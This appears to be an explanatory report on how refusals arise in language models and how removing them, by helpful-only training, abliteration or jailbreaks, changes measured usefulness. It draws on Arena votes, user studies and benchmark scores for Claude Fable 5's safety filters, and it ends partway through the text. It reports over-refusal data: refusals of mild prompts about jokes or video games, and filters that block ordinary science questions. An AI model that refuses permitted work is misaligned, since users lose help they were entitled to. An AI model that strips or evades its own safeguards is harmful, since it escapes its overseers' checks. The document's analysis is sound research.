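# Refusal removal and the measured usefulness of helpful-only and uncensored language models

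## How models come to refuse, and how usefulness is scored

A large language model is a program that continues text. A refusal is a response that declines a request the model could have attempted. Companies train the chat assistants they build from these models to refuse some requests, mostly to keep them from helping with weapons, crime or self-harm. Other people remove refusals by training the model further or editing its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), or get around them by wording a request so that the model answers. Developers also build versions without refusals for their own tests.

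Removing a model's refusals should make it more useful, because it then answers questions it used to turn away, but it may also make its other answers worse. A user rating or benchmark score combines both effects, so the score alone does not show how much each contributed. Separating them requires some knowledge of where refusals come from and how the people who run ratings and benchmarks score them.

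### From text predictor to assistant

A model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, a phase called pretraining. This gives it most of its knowledge, but it does not yet reliably answer questions, let alone decline them. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes this sequence and mentions the crowd workers who help improve the company's models by choosing between answers.

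Post-training often starts with supervised examples. The developer collects prompts paired with good answers and adjusts the weights to make each word of those answers more probable. If some of the prompts are harmful and paired with refusals, the model also learns to refuse. This requires few refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the examples and the trained model responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. It adds that general ability typically does not suffer. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the recipe of Olmo 3, an openly documented model family, which uses 2.1 million supervised examples. One safety dataset supplies 10,957 of them, or about 0.5%.

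Preference training usually follows. The model is given two answers to the same prompt, one marked better, and training shifts its weights towards the better one. In the safety training described in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the model itself generates several answers to a harmful prompt. If these include both a refusal and an unsafe answer, the two are kept as a pair, with the refusal marked better. In Olmo 3 this stage added rather little. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 98.8 on WildGuard-Test, a safety benchmark, after the supervised stage and 99.8 after the preference stage. The reasoning version of the same size went from 90.2 to 93.9, but on a set of known jailbreak prompts it scored 19.3 and then 19.6, so a model that refuses most plainly harmful requests can still comply with many disguised ones.

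Developers find it easier to make a model refuse than to make it refuse the right requests. A model that refuses a request that is actually harmless is said to over-refuse. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes supervised training on examples that reason about the refusal policy, followed by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) on both benign and harmful queries. The resulting boundary between what models refuse and what they answer varies widely between developers. According to *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), the released chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complies with roughly 70% of the requests in a benchmark of clearly harmful ones.

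Harmlessness training is any training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests or soften its answers to them, and its side effects seem to depend on how developers carry it out. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to decline unsafe requests and questions they did not know the answer to. Teaching safety refusals first and knowledge refusals second gave high safety refusal rates but substantially lower general ability. The reverse order kept general ability intact and still produced both kinds of refusal.

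Some refusals come from a safety classifier, a system separate from the model that blocks or reroutes flagged requests before or while the model answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's design. An earlier version checked the prompt and the answer with separate classifiers. The newer one evaluates the answer in the context of the prompt, in two steps. A first check that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second, more accurate check that uses more compute. The earlier system refused 0.38% of production traffic and the newer one 0.05%.

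A refusal trained into a model's weights and a refusal from a classifier may look much the same to a user, and *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) puts both under one definition. But they have to be removed separately, because editing the weights does not affect a classifier that runs beside the model, and the trained refusals remain when the classifier is switched off.

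### Four kinds of model that do not refuse

The labels in this area overlap in casual use. It helps to ask what somebody changed, and who that was.

| Kind of model | What changes | Who changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | The training: it leaves out harmlessness training | The developer, usually for internal tests |
| Uncensored | The training or the weights, before a public release | Whoever publishes the model, often an outsider |
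| Abliterated | The weights, through a direct edit | Anyone who holds the weights |
| Jailbroken | The input only | Any user |

A developer makes a helpful-only model by training it only to follow instructions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI made one from GPT-4o. The company filtered safety-related queries and refusals out of the post-training data, then trained the model with a reward for answering every query. Bowen and colleagues point out that developers often train for refusal alongside other aims, so there may be no checkpoint from before harmlessness training to use as a helpful-only version. In that case, the developer has to build one specially.

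A model can be both "uncensored", which describes a release, and "abliterated", which describes a method. Abliteration edits the weights so that the model can no longer represent its refusal direction, an internal signal whose presence causes refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a signal in 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Unlike earlier methods, which removed refusals by fine-tuning, the edit needs no examples of harmful answers and no further training. Arditi and colleagues call it a "white-box jailbreak", but a jailbreak in the narrower sense is an input that leaves the weights unchanged. Any loss of quality it causes, known as the jailbreak tax, affects only the answer to that input, and the model answers the next ordinary question as well as usual.

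One commercial arrangement fits none of the four rows. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic gives Mythos 5.1 more permissive safeguards in biology and cybersecurity for vetted users. Mythos 5.1 still refuses malicious coding requests at about the same rate as other recent Claude models, so Anthropic used a separate helpful-only version for a test of influence campaigns. In the same kind of test on Claude Opus 5, the fully trained model refused the tasks, so its results didn't show what it could have done. Anthropic found the helpful-only version well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation.

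### Votes and answer keys

Researchers mostly measure usefulness by paired preference or benchmark accuracy. In paired preference, people choose which of two answers they like better. Benchmark accuracy is the share of a fixed set of questions that a model gets right.

The best-known source of paired preferences is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a public website on which a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Chatbot Arena*, name human satisfaction as the ultimate thing to measure. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the votes feed a Bradley–Terry rating, a statistical model for paired comparisons. It assigns each model a strength s, and the probability that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

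P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

This scheme doesn't assign a refusal a fixed value. A refusal is one of the two responses being compared, and whether it wins depends on the voter's taste and what the other model wrote. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 such comparisons. Suppose a model refuses a share r of the prompts, and wins a share w of the votes when it answers and a share v when it refuses. Its overall win share is then (1 − r) × w + r × v. How much refusing lowers that share depends on the gap between w and v, and v can only be measured from votes.

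Arena's leaderboard lists only publicly available models, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). An uncensored model with open weights could qualify, but an internal helpful-only model could not, so the public ratings don't directly compare a company's product with its helpful-only version.

People who run benchmarks choose how to score a refusal, and their choices differ. Many count it as a wrong answer, while others drop the question and compute accuracy over the rest. On a safety benchmark, a refusal can be the right answer. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench*, for example, scores a refusal 0 on benign prompts and 1 on toxic ones. Scoring can also vary within a study. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) filtered refusals out of three accuracy tests and counted them as correct on a fourth, about disinformation. When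 a system uses fallback, sending a flagged request to a second model, the score partly reflects the second model's performance, as Anthropic reports for Fable 5 on cyber tasks.

The way refusals are scored can largely determine the result. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested models on screening genetic sequences for hazards. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 76% of the toxin sequences and 7% of the benign ones. The rate of detected toxins changed by an order of magnitude depending on whether refusals were left out or counted as hazard warnings.

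The measured refusal rate depends on the rule for identifying refusals. Arditi and colleagues searched answers for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and note that this doesn't measure whether the rest of an answer is coherent. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) used another language model to classify answers, with instructions to count partial and heavily caveated answers as non-refusals, and garbled ones too unless they clearly refuse. Under both rules, a model that has stopped refusing but now produces nonsense gets a refusal rate of zero, and the damage shows up only when someone checks whether the answers are right.

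### The score identity

For a benchmark that counts refusals as wrong, the arithmetic is short. Let r be the refusal rate, the share of questions the model declines, and let a be its conditional accuracy, the share it gets right among those it answers. Then

score = (1 − r) × a

If a model refuses 10% of the questions (r = 10%) and answers 80% of the rest correctly (a = 80%), its score is 0.9 × 80% = 72%. If removing the refusals leaves accuracy at 80%, the score rises eight points to 80% without any gain in ability. If the removal damages the model and accuracy falls to 70%, the score drops to 70%, even though the model now answers every question. Removing refusals therefore raises the score only if accuracy stays above 72%.

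In general, removing refusals raises a model's score only if the share of accuracy it loses is smaller than the share of questions it used to refuse. A model that refuses 10% of a test can lose up to a tenth of its accuracy before its score falls. If it refuses only 0.4%, even slight damage lowers the score. The refusal rate depends on both the model and the test. Anthropic's classifiers refused one production exchange in two thousand, but in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026), Claude Fable 5 refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. The comparison is loose because the systems differ as well as the prompts, but most people rarely ask about subjects like receptor pharmacology.

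The worked example assumes that the refused questions are as easy as the answered ones. They may not be. Call the accuracy that an undamaged model would reach on the refused questions b. After a removal that does no harm, the score is (1 − r) × a + r × b, and the gain shrinks as b falls:

| Accuracy on the refused questions (b) | Score after harmless removal | Share of accuracy the model can lose before the gain is gone |
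|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 10% |
| 50% | 77% | 6.5% |
| 20% | 74% | 2.7% |
| 0% | 72% | none |

The break-even score is 72% in every row, but the new score varies, and so does the amount that damage to the model could lower it before it reaches break-even. In the second row, accuracy over the answered questions falls from 80% before the removal to 77% after it because the model is answering harder questions than before. This drop could be mistaken for a loss of ability, but the model has lost none.

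Okonkwo and colleagues report that Fable 5 refused 222 (17.4%) of the 1,273 questions in MedQA, a set in the style of the American medical licensing exam. It scored 79.7% with refusals counted as wrong and 96.6% on the questions it answered. The first score equals the second multiplied by the share of questions answered, to within rounding. From these figures alone, if removing the refusals didn't change accuracy on the other questions, the new score could be anywhere from 79.7%, if the model got every previously refused question wrong, to 97.2%, if it got them all right.

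Other models' results narrow the range. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 all correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions Fable 5 missed. Only 36 of those misses were wrong answers, so all three models must have correctly answered at least 179 of the 222 questions it refused. If Fable 5 got just those 179 right, it would score about 94%. The basic-science part of the exam supplied 92.3% of the refused questions and 45.1% of the answered ones, but the refused questions were evidently not very hard. This is less clear for other benchmarks. All three models correctly answered 83.3% of the questions Fable 5 missed on MedQA, but 34.6% on PubMedQA and 13.0% on MedXpertQA, a set of specialist board questions, where the misses look more like hard items.

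One finding is that Fable 5 meets or exceeds every other model when refusals are excluded. On MedQA, this compares its 96.6% on the 1,051 questions it answered with GPT-5's 96.0% on all 1,273, so the two scores cover different sets of questions. Scoring both models only on the questions they both answered is sounder. The same applies when comparing one model before and after a change. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, fine-tuning Llama-70B for warmth cut its MedQA refusals from 633 to 50, so an accuracy figure that excludes refusals covers several hundred more answers after the tuning.

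## What refusals cost in user ratings

Pasch measured how often people on Arena vote for a refusal, using votes from before January 2025. He kept the 49,938 of 57,477 comparisons with a single prompt, because in longer conversations people may reword a refused request or try a jailbreak.

### How Arena's voters treat a refusal

Pasch used a classifier to find the refusals among nearly 100,000 answers. To build it, he searched for phrases such as "I cannot", labeled 3,500 answers by hand from the pairs the search found, and trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to reproduce the labels. The labels distinguish ethical limits, such as harm or illegality, from technical ones, such as having no live data. They also distinguish refusals from disclaimers, where the model states a reservation and then attempts the task.

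The classifier matched the hand labels on 88% of the answers held back for testing. Its error rate may be different on the whole dataset, where 87% of the answers were ordinary, compared with only about 41% of the hand-labeled answers.

| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | n/a |
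| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Models that refuse often might also be worse overall, which would exaggerate the penalty for refusing. Pasch therefore used a regression to control for the model, the type of answer it competed against, and the length of both answers. An ethical refusal still had a win rate 37 percentage points lower than an ordinary answer, and a technical refusal 21 points lower. He suggests that people take an ethical refusal as a judgment on them and a technical one as a limitation of the model. This is plausible, but the voting data doesn't include voters' reasons.

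Users penalize refusals less when the request is clearly harmful. Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation service, which flags content such as violence, hate and illegal activity. Ethical refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of votes and lost 43%, while those of unflagged prompts won 7% and lost 55%. Unflagged prompts accounted for 70% of all ethical refusals, and many concerned jokes or cheating in video games.

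If the model would have won as often as it lost by answering these prompts, roughly three quarters of the votes it lost through ethical refusals came from unflagged prompts. A developer could recover much of the lost rating by refusing fewer mild requests, though this kind of filter also misses some harmful ones. The breakdown by type of harm is less reliable because the rates for sexual and violent prompts are identical in every column, even though one row covers 42 refusals and the other 234. This looks like a copying error.

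Longer ethical refusals also did better, with a win rate 9 points higher for each standard deviation of length. But length helps any answer on Arena, by about 8 points per standard deviation in Pasch's full data, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes strong preferences for length and formatting on a rival leaderboard. Voters may simply like long text, though length had no reliable effect for technical refusals. Staying closer to the subject of the prompt raised the win rate by 2.5 points for technical refusals and by only 1.6 points for ethical ones.

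### Five responses to the same question

On Arena, the wording of a refusal varies with the prompt that provoked it, so their effects on ratings are hard to separate. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled both in *Let Them Down Easy!*. In their study, 480 people in the United States each rated eight exchanges, for a total of 3,840 ratings. The 20 questions sounded harmless, and each came with a role for the participant to play. For a question about how companies prevent network intrusions, the participant might play an IT specialist protecting an employer or an attacker looking for a way around the defenses.

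GPT-4o wrote five responses to every question. In one group of participants, benign askers got full answers and malicious askers got some form of refusal, and in the other group this was reversed. The first row of the table gives the baseline rating for a full answer on a scale from 1 to 7, and the other rows give the difference from that baseline.

| Response | What the model does | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness |
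|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | Answers completely | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.96 |
| Partial compliance | Gives vague, general information and doesn't mention holding back | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.62 |
| Redirection | Declines and offers something related | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.71 |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.45 |
| Direct refusal | Declines without elaboration | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.36 |

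Participants rated partial compliance highest of the four kinds of refusal, probably because it doesn't look like a refusal. When asked how far the chatbot had complied, they scored partial compliance 1.3 points below a full answer and direct refusal 4.2 points below. Their satisfaction depended mostly on whether the response shared as much as they expected.

The result may overstate how useful partial compliance is. Many of the questions could be answered adequately in general terms, and participants didn't have to act on the answers, which would have shown them what was missing. They even rated partial compliance as slightly more transparent than a refusal that gave its reason. Someone who needed working code or an exact dose would notice the missing details sooner.

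The asker's motive had almost no effect on average. On a scale from 0 to 1, its effect size was 0.02 for helpfulness and practically zero for everything else, while the effect size of matching expectations reached 0.73 for satisfaction. But motive did change how users reacted to refusals. Partial compliance lowered satisfaction by about 0.8 points when the asker's role was benign and by about 2 points when it was malicious.

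This seems to contradict Pasch's finding that people mind a refusal less when the request is harmful. The prompts may explain the difference. Pasch's flagged prompts were harmful as written, but those in Zheng and colleagues' experiment were worded innocently and only the assigned role implied harmful intent, so a refusal could look unjustified whichever role a participant had. The researchers also could not check that participants stayed in their roles.

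The same researchers then scored the five responses with five reward models, which rate answers so that developers can train chatbots towards higher-rated ones, and with GPT-4o as a judge. These models often ranked partial compliance last, and several ranked direct refusal first when the prompt included a malicious motive. Their rankings were not consistent, though, and two preferred full compliance on a set of harmful-sounding questions whatever the motive.

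A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to refuse in a way people dislike, and the nine chatbots in the study did use partial compliance less than other kinds of refusal. In earlier user studies, people generally preferred refusals with explanations and alternatives to bare denials, according to the summary in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that most of the models it tested justify their refusals on ethical grounds, so developers have not moved far from the least popular kind of refusal.

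### From votes to rating points

Leaderboards often express strength on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. It is the Bradley–Terry rating in different units, chosen so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If a model wins a share p of its votes against a rival, the gap between their ratings is

gap = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

Take a model that is exactly even with its rivals whenever it answers, and assume that the rivals never refuse. It refuses 5% of prompts and wins 10% of the votes on those. Its win rate is then 0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 10% = 48%, and its rating is about 14 points lower than it would be without refusals. Other refusal rates, with the same 10%, give these results:

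| Prompts refused | Win rate | Change in Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.6% | −3 |
| 5% | 48% | −14 |
| 10% | 46% | −28 |
| 20% | 42% | −56 |

The refusal rate affects the rating far more than how gracefully the model refuses. At a 5% refusal rate, a model that won no votes on refused prompts would lose 17 points, only three more than in the example. Ethical refusals made up 2.7% of answers in Pasch's data, and at that rate the model in the example would lose between 7 and 8 points.

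The estimated rating loss depends on how ties are counted. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a draw in arena-style voting also moves both models' ratings. In Pasch's data, ethical refusals tied 41% of the time. If each tie counts as half a win, a refusal scores an average of 28.5% of a win and the 5% model loses about 7 points, half the earlier estimate. If ties are left out, the loss is about 13 points.

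As with benchmark scores, slight damage from removing the refusals would cancel the gain. If the model now answers everything but wins only 48% of all votes, its win rate is the same as before.

### Refusals and market share

The 14-point loss depends on rival models answering the prompts that a model refuses. If every model refused the same prompts, those refusals would not lower any model's rating relative to the others. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025), a London School of Economics study, examines what this means for competition between companies.

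They fit a discrete-choice model to votes from LMArena, now called Arena. Such a model assumes that people pick the option they value most, and uses their choices to estimate those values. Here people choose whether to write a safe or a risky prompt, and which language model gives the best response, given that it might refuse. Moderation can therefore change what people ask as well as how they vote, whereas a win rate for refusals leaves out the effect on what they ask.

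In these estimates, proprietary models give better responses and hold larger market shares than open-source models, but refuse more often. Their stricter moderation makes the market less concentrated, because weaker open-source models can compete for the risky prompts that proprietary models refuse. Requiring all developers to follow one moderation policy could increase concentration in favor of proprietary models, because open-source models would lose their advantage on risky prompts and have to compete on quality alone.

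The logic is sound, but the market shares should be read with some caution. They assume that Arena's visitors would choose products the same way they vote, although voting doesn't involve choosing a supplier or paying for a subscription. The effect of a uniform policy is a prediction from the fitted model, since nobody has observed a market with such a policy.

### People and model judges

Human votes are slow to collect, so developers often ask a language model to pick the better of two answers. A second study by Pasch, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), used GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, to judge nearly all of the same Arena comparisons. Ethical refusals won 8% of the comparisons when people judged them, 31% when GPT-4o did and 27% when Llama did.

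Part of this fourfold difference comes from ties, which people used much more. GPT-4o declared ties in 19% of the comparisons involving an ethical refusal, against 41% for people, while the share of losses hardly changed (50% against 51%). A fairer comparison drops the ties and asks how often each kind of answer won when the judge chose a winner:

| Judge | Ordinary answer | Ethical refusal | Technical refusal |
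|---|---|---|---|
| Arena users | 52% | 14% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 38% | 31% |
| Llama 3 70B | 52% | 32% | 27% |

The gap is still large for ethical refusals but nearly disappears for technical ones. The two models are therefore lenient specifically towards ethical refusals, which people penalize most, and not towards refusals in general. In the worked example, a model that refuses 5% of prompts would lose about 13 points with human judges and about 4 with GPT-4o. An evaluation that relies on a judge like GPT-4o will understate how much more people would like a model after its refusals are removed.

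Pasch attributes the leniency to the judges' own safety training but could not test this. The way developers evaluate judges may add to the leniency. The rubrics in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) define refusal as the correct response to dangerous and offensive requests and instruct the judge to penalize compliance, which is reasonable for those requests. But a judge selected on such tests might also favor refusals of requests about jokes and video games, where most refusals in the Arena data were responses to prompts that had not been flagged. Both of Pasch's judges date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

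### What a vote says about helpfulness

A person who asks for something harmful and gets it may well vote for the answer, but that vote doesn't reflect the views of anyone the answer might hurt. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants playing malicious roles also preferred full compliance. Votes on mild requests are better evidence, because the asker is usually the only person affected. Lower ratings therefore reflect both over-refusal, which is a real loss of usefulness, and refusals that most bystanders might defend.

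User voting can also lower a model's rating for being honest about its limits. Technical refusals won only 13% of the time against ordinary answers, yet a model without live data is right to decline to quote today's gold price. Some of the answers that beat such refusals may have been invented, and a visitor who doesn't check can't tell. A model that refuses less could therefore get a higher rating while giving more false answers.

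Arena's visitors chose to use a site for comparing chatbots, and Pasch warns against treating them as typical of users in other fields, cultures or languages. The refusals they see may also be atypical. Lipphardt et al. (2026) found that major commercial models moderate more strictly in their web apps than through their programming interfaces (APIs), so a leaderboard that collects answers through APIs would show fewer refusals than web app users see.

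The evidence on what happens when someone removes a model's refusals is also indirect. Pasch's comparisons are observational. His regression holds the model constant, but the prompts the model refused were different from the ones it answered. Kireyev and Vitorino's results on uniform moderation are simulated. A direct test would have people rate one model with and without its refusals on the same prompts.

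In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote both the refusals and the full answers, so the gap of 3.45 points in satisfaction can't come from one model being better than another. But GPT-4o refused because it was instructed to, even on harmless questions such as how vaccines work, and its training and weights stayed the same throughout. The ratings show how much people dislike being refused, but not whether a model still writes equally good answers after its refusals are removed. Early comparisons between helpful-only assistants and assistants with harmlessness training could begin to test that.

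## What refusals and safety filters cost in benchmark scores

Benchmarks have answer keys, so anyone can calculate how much refusals lower a score once the evaluator says how refusals are scored. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is the most useful case. Its safety filters blocked so many ordinary science questions that independent evaluators had to choose a rule for scoring them, and some published scores under more than one rule. Anthropic also gives a small group of vetted partners the same weights under the name Claude Mythos 5, without the added filters for biology and cybersecurity. It has published scores for both versions on a few benchmarks.

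### From a flag to a refusal or a fallback

Fable 5's new safety classifiers detect cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, work on building frontier language models, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). For cybersecurity, Anthropic follows the two-step design of its earlier classifiers. The first step is a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations, and the second is a separate language model. The two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. The system also blocks dual-use work, which could help defenders as well as attackers.

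Anthropic's own apps answer a flagged request with Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and tell the user about the switch. The API, which most evaluators use, blocks such requests by default and returns a category for the refusal. Developers can retry them on another model themselves or turn on automatic fallback.

Safety filters may flag a long task only after many turns. On ExploitBench, which tests a model's ability to write attacks on a browser engine, Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. When fallback is on, Opus 4.8 may then finish a task that Fable 5 began.

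Anthropic says it prioritized coverage over precision in its safety filters so that it could launch sooner. It therefore expected them to block some harmless requests, and benchmarks contain many harmless science questions.

### Three scores for one test

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and the filters flag 8 of them. The model gets 90% of the other 92 right, and the fallback model would get 80% of the flagged ones right. The evaluator can then report any of three scores:

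| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal counts as zero | 92 × 0.9 | 82.8 | What does a developer get from this model with no fallback? |
| The fallback answer counts | 82.8 + 8 × 0.8 | 89.2 | What does a user of the whole product get? |
| Flagged questions are dropped | 82.8 / 92 | 90.0 | How accurate is the model on questions the filters let through? |

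With its filters off, the model's score could be anything from 82.8 to 90.8, depending on b, its accuracy on the flagged questions. None of the scores above measures this, and dropping the flagged questions gives the right figure only if b is also 90%.

It is risky to assume that the questions a model answers are representative of the ones it refuses. LatchBio, which makes biology benchmarks, found that Fable 5.1, the September successor, refused some kinds of task more than others. The problem grows with the share of questions a model refuses. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, compared an unreleased model with "refusal-corrected" scores for other models on its biology tests. On two of the tests, the only models ahead of it were Opus 4 and GPT 5.4, which refuse between 35% and 90% of the questions. Their lead on the remaining questions may be due as much to which questions remain as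 to the models' ability.

Let f be the share of questions the filters flag, b the main model's accuracy on those questions without filters, and c the fallback model's accuracy on them. Turning on fallback adds f × c to the score, but the score is still f × (b − c) lower than it would be without filters. If the fallback model is nearly as accurate as the main one, the filters can flag many questions with little effect on the score.

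### How evaluators scored Fable 5

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its release with fallback turned on, and counted answers from Opus 4.8 toward Fable 5's score. Fable 5 came first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of ten benchmarks, with 64.9. About 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, went to Opus 4.8. The rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and only 2% on GDPval-AA, a set of professional work tasks.

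Anthropic had said that fallback occurs in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That is compatible with the benchmark figure, because a benchmark with many graduate-level science questions doesn't represent what customers typically ask, and Anthropic counted sessions rather than tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that rerouted requests still count toward billing.

Vals AI, another evaluator, also ran Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as a fallback, but published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, gives both sets. The overall Vals Index score fell slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

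The two GPQA scores imply that the filters flagged between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions. The minimum is the 37.6 percentage points that answers from Opus 4.8 contributed, and the maximum is what remains after the 55.6% that Fable 5 answered correctly by itself. Opus 4.8 must therefore have got at least about 85% of the flagged questions right. A chemistry student using the app would hardly have noticed the filters, but a developer using the API's default settings would have got no useful answer to about two in five questions.

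According to the newsletter, Vals AI also reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI's own *Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes only a high rate of refusals, "especially on bio and cyber-related questions", and names Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPQA, MMLU Pro and MMMU as the benchmarks most affected. Fable 5 may have refused nearly all the questions in some narrow biology sets, but it can't have done so on GPQA as a whole, because it got more than half of those questions right without Opus 4.8.

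Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, reports separate results for the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and those that Opus 4.8 took over. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, against 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks Opus 4.8 took over and 22.0% overall. Separate scores are more informative than a single one, but these figures are slightly inconsistent. The newsletter reports that about 35% of tasks were refused, which would give a combined pass rate of 21%, so tasks were probably counted differently for the refusal share and the pass rates.

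For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens (the word fragments that models generate). This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 8%, which was a share of tasks, because a rerouted task can take few tokens or many.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to apply all three scoring rules to real results. Vals AI published the fallback and zero scores, and the last column follows from its task counts:

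| Benchmark | Tasks with fallback | Refusal is zero | Fallback counts | Flagged tasks dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 79.0% | 85.0% | 86.5% |
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 10.7% | 22.9% | 41.8% |

On SRE Bench, the score varies by a factor of four depending on how fallback tasks are counted. Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, but only 32 of the 195 tasks with fallback ended in a pass. Either the fallback models were much weaker or the flagged tasks were harder, and these results don't show which. The filters also affected Legal Research Bench, where counting fallback-assisted tasks as failures lowered the score by about one point.

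### The same weights with and without the filters

Anthropic's comparison avoids that difficulty because Mythos 5 also attempted the flagged tasks. The company's results summary gives scores for both versions on four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro use real software problems, Terminal-Bench uses command-line tasks, and OSWorld-Verified uses tasks on a computer desktop.

| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5, with fallback | Opus 4.8 |
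|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5 | 95 | 88.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3 | 80 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |

Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 is the nearest thing to a controlled experiment on a frontier model. Their weights are identical, so the filters can't have made Fable 5's own answers worse, and any real difference in score comes from requests that went to Opus 4.8. However, Mythos 5 is not a helpful-only model. It responded harmlessly to 97.09% of harmful test requests, compared with 96.94% for Fable 5. The comparison therefore measures how much the filters lower scores, but not the effect of the refusals trained into both models.

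On three of the benchmarks, the filters lowered scores by half a point or less. Anthropic gives Fable 5's two SWE-bench scores as whole numbers, so those small gaps may be partly due to rounding. Opus 4.8 trails Mythos 5 by 7 and 11 points on these two tests, so fallback to Opus 4.8 must have been fairly rare or happened on tasks that it could also do.

Terminal-Bench is the only benchmark with a clear gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with Fable 5 scoring 3.7 points lower. Opus 4.8 took over in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did equally well on the rest, Mythos 5 would have to beat Opus 4.8 by about 18 points on the flagged trials to explain the gap. Yet Mythos 5 leads Opus 4.8 by only 5.3 points over the full test. If its lead had been the same on the flagged trials, the filters would have lowered Fable 5's score by about 1.1 points.

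The newer model's advantage may be greatest on tasks that look like hacking, or a mid-task handover may itself hurt performance. Chance could also explain part of the gap, since Mythos 5's score comes from 445 trials and could easily be off by a point or more.

All four paired benchmarks involve coding or operating a computer. Anthropic published no pairs for science questions, where evaluators saw most of the fallback. It reported 94.1% for Mythos 5 on GPQA Diamond, close to the 93.18% that Vals AI measured for Fable 5 with fallback, but the two organizations ran separate tests. Differences in test setup probably explain most of the six-point gap on Humanity's Last Exam, where Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools in Anthropic's test and Fable 5 scored 53% in Artificial Analysis's. Opus 4.8 also scored higher in Anthropic's test, with 49.8% compared with no more than 46% in Artificial Analysis's.

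On cybersecurity tests, the filters fire so consistently that Anthropic treats Fable 5 as equal to Opus 4.8 and reports no separate scores. If that is right, the filters lower scores by very different amounts depending on the task. Mythos 5 reproduced 83.8% of the known software flaws in a test called CyberGym, compared with 78.1% for Opus 4.8. It built a working attack on the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic intended this loss, since the filters exist to keep the ability to build such attacks from the public.

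### Harmless questions that set off the filters

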